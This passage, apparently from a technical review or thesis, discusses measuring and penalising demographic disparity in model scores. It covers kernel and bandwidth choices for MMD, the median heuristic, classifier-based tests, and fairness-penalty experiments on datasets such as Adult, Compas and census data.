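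Ritov and colleagues applied the test to 98,441 car insurance quotes for a single driver profile, a 30-year-old female teacher with a clean record, in different zip codes. The factor was risk, measured by the average liability payout per insured car in each zip code. For seven of nine insurers in California, the test rejected the hypothesis that quotes were independent of the minority share of the population, given risk, with p-values below 0.001. The exceptions were Berkshire Hathaway (p = 0.488) and Mercury (p = 0.925). In Illinois and Texas, the test rejected the hypothesis for every insurer tested.

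The p-values may overstate the evidence. The test treats zip codes as independent, but neighbouring areas have similar populations and probably similar prices. The risk measure also covers all drivers in a zip code, not just those who fit the profile.

For one insurer, Progressive, splitting zip codes into two groups by minority share gave a p-value of 0.698 with the cut at 30 percent, below 0.001 at 50 percent, and 0.110 at 70 percent. Turning a continuous attribute into two groups hides differences within each group, so an auditor can reach a different conclusion by moving the cut.

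The same data show how small a statistically significant difference can be. In a regression for another insurer's property damage premiums, the minority share of a zip code was significant at the 0.001 level after adjustment for risk. On the admittedly unrealistic assumption that the insurer covers equally many cars in every zip code, white customers paid an estimated $1.54 less on average than their risk predicted, and minority customers paid $1.65 more, with standard deviations of $25.70 and $29.20 respectively.

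### Using a classifier as the test

Another way to test parity is to see whether a classifier can predict people's group from their scores. The same 2026 thesis measures the classifier's performance by the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen member of group A a higher predicted probability of belonging to A than it gives a randomly chosen member of B, with ties counting as half. The auditor trains the classifier on one part of the data and computes the AUC on another. If scores are independent of group, the expected AUC is 0.5 for any classifier, so an AUC significantly above 0.5 is evidence against parity. The thesis tests significance with the Brunner–Munzel test, which compares two samples by ranks and needs no permutations.

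Earlier classifier tests used accuracy, which is hard to interpret when group sizes differ. With 50 people in one group and 5,000 in the other, a classifier that always predicts the larger group is right 99 percent of the time. The AUC doesn't depend on the groups' proportions. In the thesis's simulations with equally likely groups, the AUC test also had more power than the accuracy test.

On US census data, the thesis trained a model to predict income and compared its outputs for pairs of racial groups. Three of the nine pairs show the range:

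| Groups | AUC | Kolmogorov distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Other | 0.709 | 0.338 | 0.256 |
| White and Black | 0.570 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| Black and Mixed | 0.523 | 0.055 | 0.023 |

(The thesis labels the Kolmogorov column as p-values, but the numbers are largest for the groups that differ most, as distances would be.) An AUC is easier to explain than an MMD. The value of 0.570 means that, for a randomly chosen White person and Black person, the one from the group with generally higher scores has the higher score about 57 percent of the time.

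This reading depends on the classifier, however. The thesis uses logistic regression, whose predicted probability can only rise or only fall as the score rises. With one score per person, its AUC therefore shows only whether one group tends to score higher. On pair B (scores of 0.1 and 0.9 in one group, 0.4 and 0.6 in the other), logistic regression has an AUC of 0.5, although a decision tree could separate the groups perfectly. Parity implies an AUC of 0.5 for every classifier, but a single classifier can have an AUC of 0.5 without parity. The population MMD with a characteristic kernel is zero only under parity, although a badly chosen bandwidth can still leave the test with little power.

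Classifier tests also leave less data for testing, because the data used to train the classifier cannot be reused in the test. If the smaller group has 50 members and the auditor splits the data in half, only 25 of them are left for the test, whereas a permutation test with a fixed kernel uses all 50. Deka and Sutherland, following earlier work, regard classifier tests as a special case of MMD tests with a learned kernel, which also need a separate training sample but tend to perform better in practice.

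## How the choice of kernel changes the result

A permutation test keeps its error rate with any kernel. The size of the MMD has no such protection, and two models can swap places when the analyst changes the kernel or its bandwidth. Pair A (groups scoring 0.49 and 0.51) and pair B (0.1 and 0.9 against 0.4 and 0.6) show how far the values move:

| Kernel | MMD, pair A | MMD, pair B |
|---|---|---|
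| Linear | 0.02 | 0 |
| Cubic polynomial | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.01 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Laplacian, σ = 0.01 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Laplacian, σ = 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| Laplacian, σ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Distance-induced | 0.14 | 0.39 |

### What each kernel detects

With the linear kernel, MMD is exactly the gap in mean scores, so it does not detect the difference in pair B. That is acceptable if the goal is equal means. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) study regression problems with this goal in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*. They object that common penalties push predictions towards full independence, which is more than the goal requires. Their measure is the variance of the groups' mean predictions. With two groups, one of which makes up a share $p$ of the population,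 this variance is $p(1-p)$ times the squared MMD under the linear kernel.

Polynomial kernels compare a fixed number of moments, which are the averages of $s$, $s^2$, $s^3$ and so on. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, write out the cubic kernel that researchers use to evaluate image generators. For a single score it is $(1+st)^3$, and

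$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 3(\Delta m_1)^2 + 3(\Delta m_2)^2 + (\Delta m_3)^2,$$

where $\Delta m_j$ is the difference between the groups' averages of $s^j$. In pair B the differences are 0, 0.15 and 0.225, which gives an MMD of 0.34. The kernel cannot detect anything beyond the third moment. The two groups with equal means and variances that the degree-two kernel cannot tell apart also have equal third moments, so the cubic kernel gives zero for them too.

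With a polynomial kernel, the MMD also depends on where the score scale has its zero. In the toy example of eleven people, the cubic kernel gives an MMD of 0.100. If the lender reports the probability of default instead of the probability of repayment, every score $s$ becomes $1-s$ and the MMD becomes 0.084, although the scores contain the same information. The Gaussian, Laplacian and distance-induced kernels each give the same MMD either way.

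Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are both characteristic, but the Laplacian is much more sensitive to small differences in score. For a small distance $d$, the Gaussian similarity is about $1 - d^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and the Laplacian similarity is about $1 - d/\sigma$. With a bandwidth of 0.1, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 have a Gaussian similarity of 0.98 and a Laplacian similarity of 0.82. This is why the Laplacian MMD for pair A is three times the Gaussian MMD.

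The distance-induced kernel is $\tfrac12(|s|+|t|-|s-t|)$. For scores between 0 and 1, it equals $\min(s,t)$, the uniform-weight threshold kernel, whose squared MMD is half the energy distance. This kernel has no bandwidth to choose. Doubling all scores doubles every squared MMD, so the ranking of models stays the same.

### Very wide and very narrow bandwidths

Under the Gaussian kernel, pair B has the larger MMD when $\sigma$ is between about 0.017 and about 6.5. Pair A has the larger MMD below and above that range, for different reasons.

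When $\sigma$ is large compared with the distances between scores, $k(s,t) \approx 1 - (s-t)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. In the three-term formula for squared MMD, the ones cancel. The average of $(S-S')^2$ within group A is twice that group's variance, and likewise for group B. Between the groups, the average of $(S-T)^2$ is the sum of the two variances plus the squared gap in means. The variances therefore cancel too, leaving

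$$\mathrm{MMD} \approx \frac{|E S - E T|}{\sigma}.$$

*Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) proves this limit for a single variable, and Radzikowski and Modrzejewski derive it for any number of dimensions. So a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear one. Differences in spread appear only in the next term of the expansion. If the means are equal, MMD is about 0.87 times the difference in variances, divided by $\sigma^2$. For pair B this is $0.13/\sigma^2$, which falls below pair A's $0.02/\sigma$ as $\sigma$ grows.

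For probabilities, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 is already wide, since no two scores have a similarity below 0.61. The Laplacian kernel is safer at wide bandwidths because it still responds to differences in spread. When $\sigma$ is large, the Laplacian kernel is approximately $1-|s-t|/\sigma$, so squared MMD approaches the energy distance divided by $\sigma$.

At the other extreme, a tiny bandwidth makes every similarity nearly zero except between scores that are tied or almost tied. For scores that take only a few values, squared MMD then approaches the sum of squared differences between the groups' shares at each value. That is 2 for pair A and 1 for pair B, and it would be the same if pair A's scores were 0.1 and 0.9. For smooth densities $p$ and $q$, it approaches

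$$\sigma\sqrt{2\pi} \int (p-q)^2\, ds,$$

which goes to zero with $\sigma$.

When the bandwidth is small, halving it halves the squared MMD but lowers the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate at parity by only about 30 percent. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, group B's density rises linearly from 0 to 2 over the same range, and the auditor has 100 people from each group. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the squared MMD is 0.064 and the standard deviation at parity is about 0.010. With $\sigma = 0.001$, they are 0.0008 and 0.0012, so the test can hardly distinguish this model from a fair one. The plug-in estimate is even less useful at tiny bandwidths. If no two people have the same score, it approaches $1/m + 1/n$ for every model, which depends only on the group sizes.

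### The median heuristic

Most analysts don't choose the bandwidth $\sigma$ by hand. The common default is the median heuristic, which sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of people in the pooled samples. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, give this rationale for it. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the similarity matrix becomes the identity matrix, and as $\sigma$ goes to infinity, every entry becomes 1. In both limits the matrix holds no information about the data, so a value in the middle range of the distances is a sensible compromise.

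There are several versions of the median heuristic for setting the kernel's bandwidth, $\sigma$. Garreau and colleagues divide the median squared distance by two before taking the square root, and note that others don't. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses the mean squared distance instead of the median. According to *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), the squared bandwidth is about twice the total variance of the data, so for a single score $\sigma$ is about 1.4 standard deviations.

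For a permutation test this is a reasonable default, since the pooled scores don't reveal who belongs to which group. For comparing models it has a serious flaw, because each model's scores determine the bandwidth used to judge that model. With two equally large groups, the median distance is 0.02 in pair A and 0.3 in pair B:

| Gaussian bandwidth | MMD, pair A | MMD, pair B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for both | 0.89 | 1.00 |
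| 0.3 for both | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Each pair's own median | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Pair B has the larger MMD when either bandwidth is used for both pairs, but the heuristic gives pair A the larger MMD. An analyst who follows this default and reports only the MMDs would rank the two models in the opposite order to the one either bandwidth gives.

The median heuristic can also fail when many scores are tied. If one of pair A's groups has 60 people and the other has 40, more than half of all pairs of people have a distance of zero, so the median distance is zero and the Gaussian kernel is undefined.

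A simple fix is to compute the median once on reference data and reuse it. *Gram-MMD* (2026), a measure of how realistic generated images look, takes its bandwidth from a fixed set of anchor images rather than from the images under evaluation. A lender could similarly compute the bandwidth from its current model's scores and apply it to every candidate model, though the choice would still be somewhat arbitrary.

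### Squeezed scores, logits and ranks

A fixed bandwidth creates a different problem. Suppose a developer moves every score in pair B nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that the scores become 0.46 and 0.54 in one group and 0.49 and 0.51 in the other. Everyone keeps their rank, and every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but the Gaussian MMD with $\sigma = 0.1$ drops from 1.03 to 0.12. This happens because dividing all distances by ten has the same effect as multiplying the bandwidth by ten. The disparity now appears at a threshold of 0.52 instead of 0.7.

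When a fairness penalty applies to predicted probabilities, the prediction loss limits how much a model can squeeze its scores together, because probabilities confined to a narrow range fit the labels badly. This protection is weaker when the penalty applies to an internal representation, because a later layer can stretch the values out again. The median heuristic removes the problem by shrinking the bandwidth along with the scores, but it makes the resulting discrepancies no longer comparable between models.

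*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* proposes another way to reduce sensitivity to scale. Its divergence depends on the angle between the two groups' average feature vectors instead of the distance between them:

$$D_{CS} = -2\log \frac{\langle \mu_A, \mu_B\rangle}{\lVert\mu_A\rVert\,\lVert\mu_B\rVert}.$$

The paper argues that MMD can be large merely because the groups' predictions have different variances. This is hardly a defect for demographic parity, since predictions with different variances don't have the same distribution. Using the angle also doesn't solve the problem of squeezing. For pair B with $\sigma = 0.1$, moving the scores towards 0.5 reduces the divergence from 9.1 to 0.011.

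The analyst also has to choose whether to apply the kernel to the model's probabilities or to their logits. The logit of a probability $s$ is $\ln(s/(1-s))$, which in logistic regression is the weighted sum of the features. Logits stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so the step from 0.98 to 0.99 is 0.70 in logits, more than the 0.61 for the step from 0.40 to 0.55. With a Gaussian kernel of any bandwidth, a model that gives everyone in one group 0.98 and everyone in the other 0.99 therefore has a larger MMD on logits than a model that gives them 0.40 and 0.55, but a smaller MMD on probabilities.

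Percentile ranks in the pooled population avoid this dependence on the scale, but they discard the size of the differences. With equally large groups, and with tied people sharing their average rank, the three inputs give these Gaussian MMDs:

| Input and bandwidth | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, σ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Logits, σ = 1 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| Ranks, σ = 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.99 |

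When the kernel is applied to ranks, pair A reaches the maximum possible MMD because everyone in one group outranks everyone in the other. Ranks therefore suit scores used only to order people, while an insurer should apply the kernel to its prices.

### Several bandwidths at once

An analyst can use several bandwidths if no single one is right. A sum of kernels is itself a kernel, and its squared MMD is the sum of the separate squared MMDs. Deka and Sutherland use a grid of Gaussian kernels when they train a network to remove information about a sensitive attribute. They warn that with one kernel, the network can learn to hide this information at a very different scale from the one the kernel detects. Using several kernels adds only modest computation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, which also mixes Gaussian kernels, reports that the computation for a batch of $b$ people with $d$ features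 and $M$ bandwidths is proportional to $b^2(d+M)$, so with many features, most of it goes to calculating distances between people.

With a grid, the analyst must still choose which bandwidths to include and how to combine their MMDs, and these choices can change which pair has the larger result. If the analyst averages the squared MMDs at bandwidths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the combined MMD is 0.77 for pair A and 0.83 for pair B. Adding a bandwidth of 0.005 makes the result larger for pair A, as does taking the largest of the three values instead of the average. Wide kernels also contribute little to the total, because their MMDs are small even when the group means differ. A grid protects well against missing a difference in training, but the combined MMD is no easier to interpret than the MMD from a single kernel.

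Aggregated tests check whether there is a difference but don't measure its size, so an auditor who wants to know how large it is needs a separate measure. MMDAgg, which Schrab and colleagues published in 2023, runs a test for each kernel in a collection and adjusts the critical values to keep the overall risk of a false rejection at the chosen level. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tried it on embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent music, audio and images. It detected a subtle change in 90 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the type of data, and wrongly rejected equality in 13 of 260 control runs (5 percent). It took about 16 times as long as a test with one kernel, but the extra time is rarely a problem when there is only one score per person.

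An analyst can also learn the kernel from data. Deka and Sutherland describe an approach by Liu and colleagues (2020) in which a neural network turns each input into features and a Gaussian kernel compares them. The analyst trains the network and the kernel on one part of the data to maximise squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, then runs the test on the rest. This suits images or long feature vectors, for which standard kernels may need unreasonably large samples. Learning the kernel helps much less when the input is a single score, and splitting the data leaves fewer people for the test. Each audited model would also get its own kernel, so the models' MMDs could not be compared.

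Normalising the distance takes less computation. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, constructed pairs of distributions that all had a squared MMD of 0.005 and tested them with samples of 50. The p-values were smaller when the average similarity within each distribution was higher, so they normalise squared MMD in the same way as Fu and colleagues. But with a Gaussian kernel the divisor always lies between 2 and 4, so it cannot compensate for a poor bandwidth. The ranking of the pairs still reverses between $\sigma = 0.01$, where the normalised values are 0.86 for pair A and 0.33 for pair B, and $\sigma = 0.1$, where they are 0.02 and 0.36.

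### A kernel based on the thresholds in use

When scores lead to decisions, the most defensible kernel is one derived from the decision rule. If a lender can say how likely each threshold is, those probabilities can serve as the weights in the threshold-weighted kernel, and the resulting MMD has the units of a selection rate.

| Thresholds, equally likely | MMD, pair A | MMD, pair B |
|---|---|---|
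| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.43 |

The ranking of the models still changes, but now the lender can explain why, and an auditor can check the reason against the lender's records.

The same weights can be used with any kernel through the transformation $v$, which Allen and colleagues call a chaining function. A Gaussian kernel on $v(s)$ would ignore differences in regions where no threshold can fall, but the result would no longer have simple units.

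This approach requires someone to commit to a range of thresholds. If the lender later uses a threshold outside that range, a low MMD offers no assurance of demographic parity. The method also works much better for a single score than for an output with several parts. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) notes that there is no standard way to obtain a transformation from a set of weights in several dimensions.

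### Experiments that varied the kernel

The clearest evidence that these choices matter in practice comes from outside fairness research. In *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021) examined programs that generate artificial networks, which researchers usually rank by the MMD between generated and real networks. The developers of three well-known programs had each used a different kernel, with parameters fixed in advance and no selection procedure. When O'Bray and colleagues varied the bandwidth from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$, along with the number of histogram bins used to summarise each network, they found that any of the three programs could rank first. They also damaged real networks step by step. With many settings the MMD hardly changed until the damage was extreme, and with some it fell as the damage increased. *Beyond MMD* (2025) also describes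 MMD as heavily dependent on the kernel and on the summary of each network.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured how bandwidth affects the power of a test, using 780 items on each side and 20 runs per setting. They compared an unchanged sample with one whose mean they had shifted, and with one they had rotated, which leaves the mean and the total variance as they were. In the music and audio data, the results for the Gaussian kernel were:

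| Squared bandwidth, as a multiple of the median squared distance | Runs that detected the shift | Runs that detected the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 to 4 of 20 | 1 to 7 of 20 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 18 to 20 of 20 |
| 1 (median heuristic) | 20 of 20 | 1 to 4 of 20 |

At the median bandwidth, MMD depended mostly on the difference in means. Across fifteen pairs of music collections, squared MMD was an almost constant 0.64 to 0.67 times the value that the wide-bandwidth formula predicts from the means alone. This dependence on means is less of a problem for a single score, which is one-dimensional and cannot be rotated. Pair B has no gap in means, but its MMD at the median bandwidth is still 0.75. A third change, which pulled one sample towards its own mean, is more relevant to scores. The Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth detected this change in every run, while the cubic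 kernel detected it in at most 6 of 20.

The median heuristic has also done well elsewhere. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which uses MMD to make parameter estimates less sensitive to bad data, tried various multiples of the median and found the median itself a reliable default. The paper suggests choosing the bandwidth on validation data as an extension. That is possible when there is a right answer to validate against, such as a known parameter, but an auditor has none because no data set reveals the "true" size of a disparity.

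In fairness research, the most direct comparison is in an appendix by Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*. Their method splits a network's internal representation of a photograph into a part that the classifier uses and a part that it doesn't, with an HSIC penalty on the dependence between the first part and gender. The task is to predict whether annotators labelled a celebrity as attractive. Each row averages five training runs:

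| Penalty | Gap in predictions between men and women, percentage points | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 84.5 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 24.7 | 80.8 |
| Gaussian, σ = 3 | 19.9 | 80.7 |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| Matérn, σ = 5 | 18.6 | 80.5 |
| Laplacian, σ = 5 | 35.4 | 78.1 |

The Matérn kernel used here is less smooth than the Gaussian but smoother than the Laplacian. Shkabrii and colleagues conclude that the method is stable across smooth kernels and a range of bandwidths, and their results support this. However, every row used the same penalty weight, and changing the kernel also changes the size of the penalty, so some of the Laplacian kernel's disadvantage might disappear with a different weight. A penalty that was too weak would normally leave accuracy higher, whereas precision dropped with the Laplacian kernel, but its results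 varied so much between runs that the drop may be chance.

The experiment used the kernel only in training and then judged all the models by the same gap in predictions, so this stability does not apply to the MMD value itself. A developer can often train successfully with any of several bandwidths, but a published MMD changes with the bandwidth even when the model stays the same.

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, found no effect of the kernel. FairCLIP fine-tunes a model that links images and text, here to recognise glaucoma, with a penalty on differences between groups. Replacing its original distance with a Gaussian or Laplacian MMD made no difference to performance. But the MMDs were small both with and without the penalty, and the difference wasn't significant. There was little disparity for either kernel to remove, so the experiment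 is weak evidence about which is better.

### What a report has to state

O'Bray and colleagues observe that MMD "has no inherent scale". An MMD of 0.20 for pair A, for example, can come from a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 or a Laplacian kernel with a bandwidth of 1. To interpret a published value, a reader needs the following:

- The input to the kernel, such as probabilities, logits, ranks or an internal representation, and any rescaling beforehand.
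- The kernel's full formula. The R package *regMMD* (2025) defines its Gaussian kernel as $\exp(-(s-t)^2/\gamma^2)$, so its bandwidth $\gamma$ is 1.41 times the $\sigma$ in the usual formula. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a parameter of γ = 1.0 for its MMD penalty. If γ multiplies the squared distance, as is common, this corresponds to σ = 0.71.
- The numerical bandwidth and the data that determined it. "Median heuristic" alone is not enough, and models under comparison need the same bandwidth.
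- Whether the value is MMD or its square, which estimator produced it, and how many people were in each group.
- A reference point. Shuffling the group labels shows what chance alone would produce. Adding 0.05 to everyone's score in one group and recomputing the MMD shows how strongly the kernel responds to a difference that readers can picture. This follows the advice of Radzikowski and Modrzejewski to state which changes a kernel can detect at the sample size used.
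- The selection rates at any threshold in use, because a small MMD can hide a large gap there.

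## Experiments that train models to match output distributions

An auditor measures the MMD of a finished model. A developer can also put it into the training objective as a fairness penalty. Training then searches for the model weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(\theta).$$

Here $L$ is the prediction loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the recorded outcomes, and the MMD compares the two groups' scores. The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls how much accuracy the developer gives up for a smaller MMD. When $\lambda$ is zero, training produces the ordinary model. Researchers usually train the same model many times with different values of $\lambda$ and plot accuracy against unfairness. One method beats another if it is more accurate at the same level of unfairness.

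Comparing two methods at the same $\lambda$ would be misleading, because the penalties have different scales. Suppose a model must give everyone in a group the same score. The two groups are equally large, 70 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B repay their loans, and the prediction loss is the average squared error. Without a penalty, the scores are 0.7 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.14 under the linear kernel, to 0.005 under a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 0.1$, and to exactly zero under the uniform-weight kernel.

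Most studies measure unfairness in these plots by a gap in selection rates or error rates at one threshold, or by the largest gap over all thresholds, and rarely by the MMD. Using these gaps makes the results more useful, because a penalty that lowered only its own value would matter little to anyone affected by the decisions.

### Why equal means are not enough

The simplest penalty is the squared difference in mean scores, which is the squared MMD with a linear kernel. Its weakness is easiest to see in how it moves individual scores. Training proceeds in small steps, and at each step the algorithm calculates how the objective would change if each score rose slightly. Take someone in group A with score $s$, and let $m$ be the number of people from group A in the calculation. If their score rises, the squared difference in means changes at the rate

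$$\frac{2}{m}\,(\text{mean of A} - \text{mean of B}),$$

while the squared MMD with the uniform-weight kernel changes at the rate

$$\frac{2}{m}\,\big(\hat R_A(s) - \hat R_B(s)\big),$$

where $\hat R_A(s)$ is group A's selection rate with the threshold at $s$. The first penalty pushes everyone in the group equally hard and stops once the means agree. The second pushes a person down if their group has the higher selection rate at their score, and up if it has the lower one. In the toy example of eleven people, the means are already equal, so the first penalty does nothing. The second raises group A's four scores of 0.4 and lowers its score of 0.9.

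Han and colleagues trained a four-layer neural network on the Adult data, which cover 45,222 people from the 1994 US census, to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. Averaged over ten runs, a penalty on the gap between men's and women's mean scores cut that gap from 25.9 to 1.3 percentage points while reducing accuracy by only half a point. But the threshold gap fell only from 21.8 to 15.6 points, and the area between the two density curves (ABPC), which can be at most 2, fell from 0.986 to 0.806. By that estimate, some rule based on the penalised scores could still select men and women at rates 40 points apart.

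Their other method was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict gender from the score and the main network's loss rises when those predictions succeed. On Adult, it reduced the threshold gap to 0.3 points but lowered accuracy from 85.5 to 76.3 percent. About three quarters of people in Adult earn 50,000 dollars or less, so this model was hardly more accurate than one that predicts a low income for everybody, which would satisfy parity trivially.

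Two larger data sets from the American Community Survey show that the mean penalty is much weaker in some cases than in others. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and gender is the protected attribute. ABCC is the average absolute threshold gap.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Mean gap | Threshold gap | ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No penalty | 81.8 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
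| Income | Mean penalty | 80.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Income | Adversarial | 78.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Employment | No penalty | 81.8 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Employment | Mean penalty | 81.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Employment | Adversarial | 77.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

After training with the mean penalty, the mean gap equals the ABCC in the income task. The gaps at different thresholds therefore all favour the same group, and the mean penalty misses very little. In the employment task, the ABCC is eight times the mean gap, so most of the remaining difference does not show up in the mean gap.

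The employment task also shows that matching distributions more closely does not always help at the threshold in use. Adversarial training lowered the ABCC from 3.3 to 1.0, but the threshold gap was slightly larger than with the mean penalty, and accuracy was almost four points lower. An employment agency with a fixed threshold would be better off with the mean penalty.

Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy, because reducing the mean gap with little loss of accuracy leaves much of the disparity in place. Their experiments are good evidence against relying on means, but they don't show that MMD solves the problem, since neither method used a penalty with a characteristic kernel.

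Equal means can also be the actual goal, as in the regression work by Petrulionyte and colleagues. The means are easy to compute for two groups, but for a continuous attribute such as age, the mean score at each age is unknown and changes whenever the model does. Their method therefore keeps re-estimating it during training, and it works for nonlinear models and for attributes with many dimensions.

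### An early test on census data

Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, compared an MMD penalty with a penalty on the correlation between score and group. They focused on systems where a positive prediction harms the person, for example by flagging a comment as abusive, so they aimed for equal false positive rates. The MMD penalty therefore compared only the scores of people whose true label was negative. This applies the usual MMD formula within one outcome class, so the results are only indirectly relevant to demographic parity.

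They used Adult again, with sex as the attribute, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and batches of 256 people. They trained each model twenty times for every value of $\lambda$ and measured accuracy and the gap in false positive rates. Without a penalty, accuracy was 84.5 percent and the gap was 0.12.

At small values of $\lambda$, the penalties performed about equally well. At larger values, the MMD penalty brought the gap below 0.01 with accuracy still above 83 percent, while the correlation penalty never brought it below 0.02. Gaussian and Laplacian kernels gave similar results.

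Prost and colleagues suggest that the correlation penalty fell short because it matches only the mean and variance of the two samples. With two groups, it actually matches only the means, because the correlation between score and group is zero whenever the means are equal, whatever the variances. The result is therefore what one would expect from the argument against mean penalties, and here the better penalty was in fact an MMD.

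But the difference is small in absolute terms, and the MMD penalty had an extra setting to tune, the bandwidth. Prost and colleagues set it close to the standard deviation of the scores after trying a range of values on the same task. Values between about 0.1 and 0.5 worked well, and smaller ones lowered accuracy. They expect this rule to work on other data, but they tested it on only one data set.

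A large $\lambda$ can also ruin a model. In one sweep, the gap fell to 0.02 but accuracy fell to 65 percent, well below the accuracy of predicting low income for everyone.

### How batch size distorts the penalty

Rychener and colleagues penalize departures from demographic parity itself. Their penalty is $\lambda$ times the energy distance, which is twice the squared MMD with the uniform-weight kernel. Much of their work concerns the small batches that neural networks train on.

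The plug-in estimate of the distance is too large in small samples. If the excess were constant, it would not affect training, because adding a constant to an objective doesn't change where the minimum lies. But it depends on the model. With $m$ people from group A and $n$ from group B in a batch, the average plug-in estimate is

$$\text{energy distance} + \frac{E|S-S'|}{m} + \frac{E|T-T'|}{n}.$$

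The extra terms are the average distances between scores within each group. Training can reduce them by giving everyone in a group nearly the same score, which makes the model less informative without making the groups more alike. The extra terms have a weight of 1/2 in a batch of four with two people from each group, and 1/25 in an evenly split batch of fifty.

Rychener and colleagues first tested the effect on simulated streaming data with ten features and a target function that changed after every 2,000 people. They used a network with 20 hidden units and $\lambda = 2$. With the biased estimate and batches of four, the test loss stopped improving after about 500 people, at a relatively high value. With batches of fifty, the loss was still falling after 4,000 people, but slowly, because the model could update only once per fifty people. With the unbiased estimate and batches of four, the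 model learned quickly and reached a low loss.

A second test used survey records on drug use from 1,885 people. The network predicted whether someone had ever used heroin, and race was the protected attribute. Without a penalty, test accuracy was at least 80 percent and the Kolmogorov distance was about 0.20, whatever the batch size. With $\lambda = 1$ and the biased estimate, the distance fell, but the results depended heavily on batch size. With the unbiased estimate, accuracy was high and unfairness was low, and the results were almost the same for every batch size.

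The correction can bias the prediction loss. If a program waits for two people from each group before it closes a batch, the batch's length depends on who happens to arrive, which causes the bias. Rychener and colleagues remove it by adding weights to the loss. With a fixed data set, it is easier to draw a set number of people from each group for every batch.

### Accuracy against the largest threshold gap

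Rychener and colleagues used four classification data sets for their main comparison: Adult, the drug survey, Compas (6,172 criminal defendants in Florida), and Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities). In Communities and Crime, the two groups are communities above and below the median share of Black residents.

Each model was trained with 25 values of $\lambda$ between 0.00001 and 10, and its test accuracy was plotted against the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference between groups in the share of outputs above any single threshold. The table gives the area under this curve, averaged over ten repetitions, with training times in brackets. A larger area is better. All three methods used a network with one hidden layer of 16 units.

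| Data set | Energy distance | Cho and colleagues | Oneto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.823 (7 s) | 0.786 (11 s) | 0.825 (416 s) |
| Communities and Crime | 0.829 (8 s) | 0.817 (14 s) | 0.829 (217 s) |
| Compas | 0.661 (10 s) | 0.667 (17 s) | 0.666 (2,299 s) |
| Adult | 0.842 (150 s) | 0.769 (141 s) | Ran out of memory |

Cho and colleagues' method trains on batches and uses biased gradients. Oneto and colleagues' method penalises the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance, and computes each step on the whole training set.

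The energy distance has a large advantage only on Adult, and some of that advantage may come from the training settings. On that dataset, Cho and colleagues' method ran with its own published settings of 200 passes through the data in batches of 512, while the energy distance ran for 500 passes in batches of 2,048. On Compas the energy distance came last, but the standard errors are 0.003 to 0.004, so the three methods are practically tied.

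Where both methods could run, the energy distance and the Sinkhorn divergence differed by at most 0.005, so the choice between them hardly affected accuracy or fairness. The energy distance ran from 26 to more than 200 times as fast. Much of this speedup comes from training on batches, which the unbiased estimate makes safe.

Rychener and colleagues compared their penalty, the energy distance, with an older method by Zafar and colleagues on linear models. The older method replaces the fairness requirement with a constraint that is easy to optimise. The energy distance did better on three data sets, by the most on the drug data (0.814 against 0.668). On Compas it did clearly worse (0.605 against 0.625) and took ten seconds, compared with less than half a second for the older method.

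They also tested regression, using the proportion of variance explained instead of accuracy. For predicting violent crime rates, a network with the energy-distance penalty had a trade-off area of 0.541, compared with 0.503 for the better of two linear methods by Berk and colleagues, and was about ten times as fast. For predicting Portuguese students' mathematics grades, the areas were 0.634 and 0.531.

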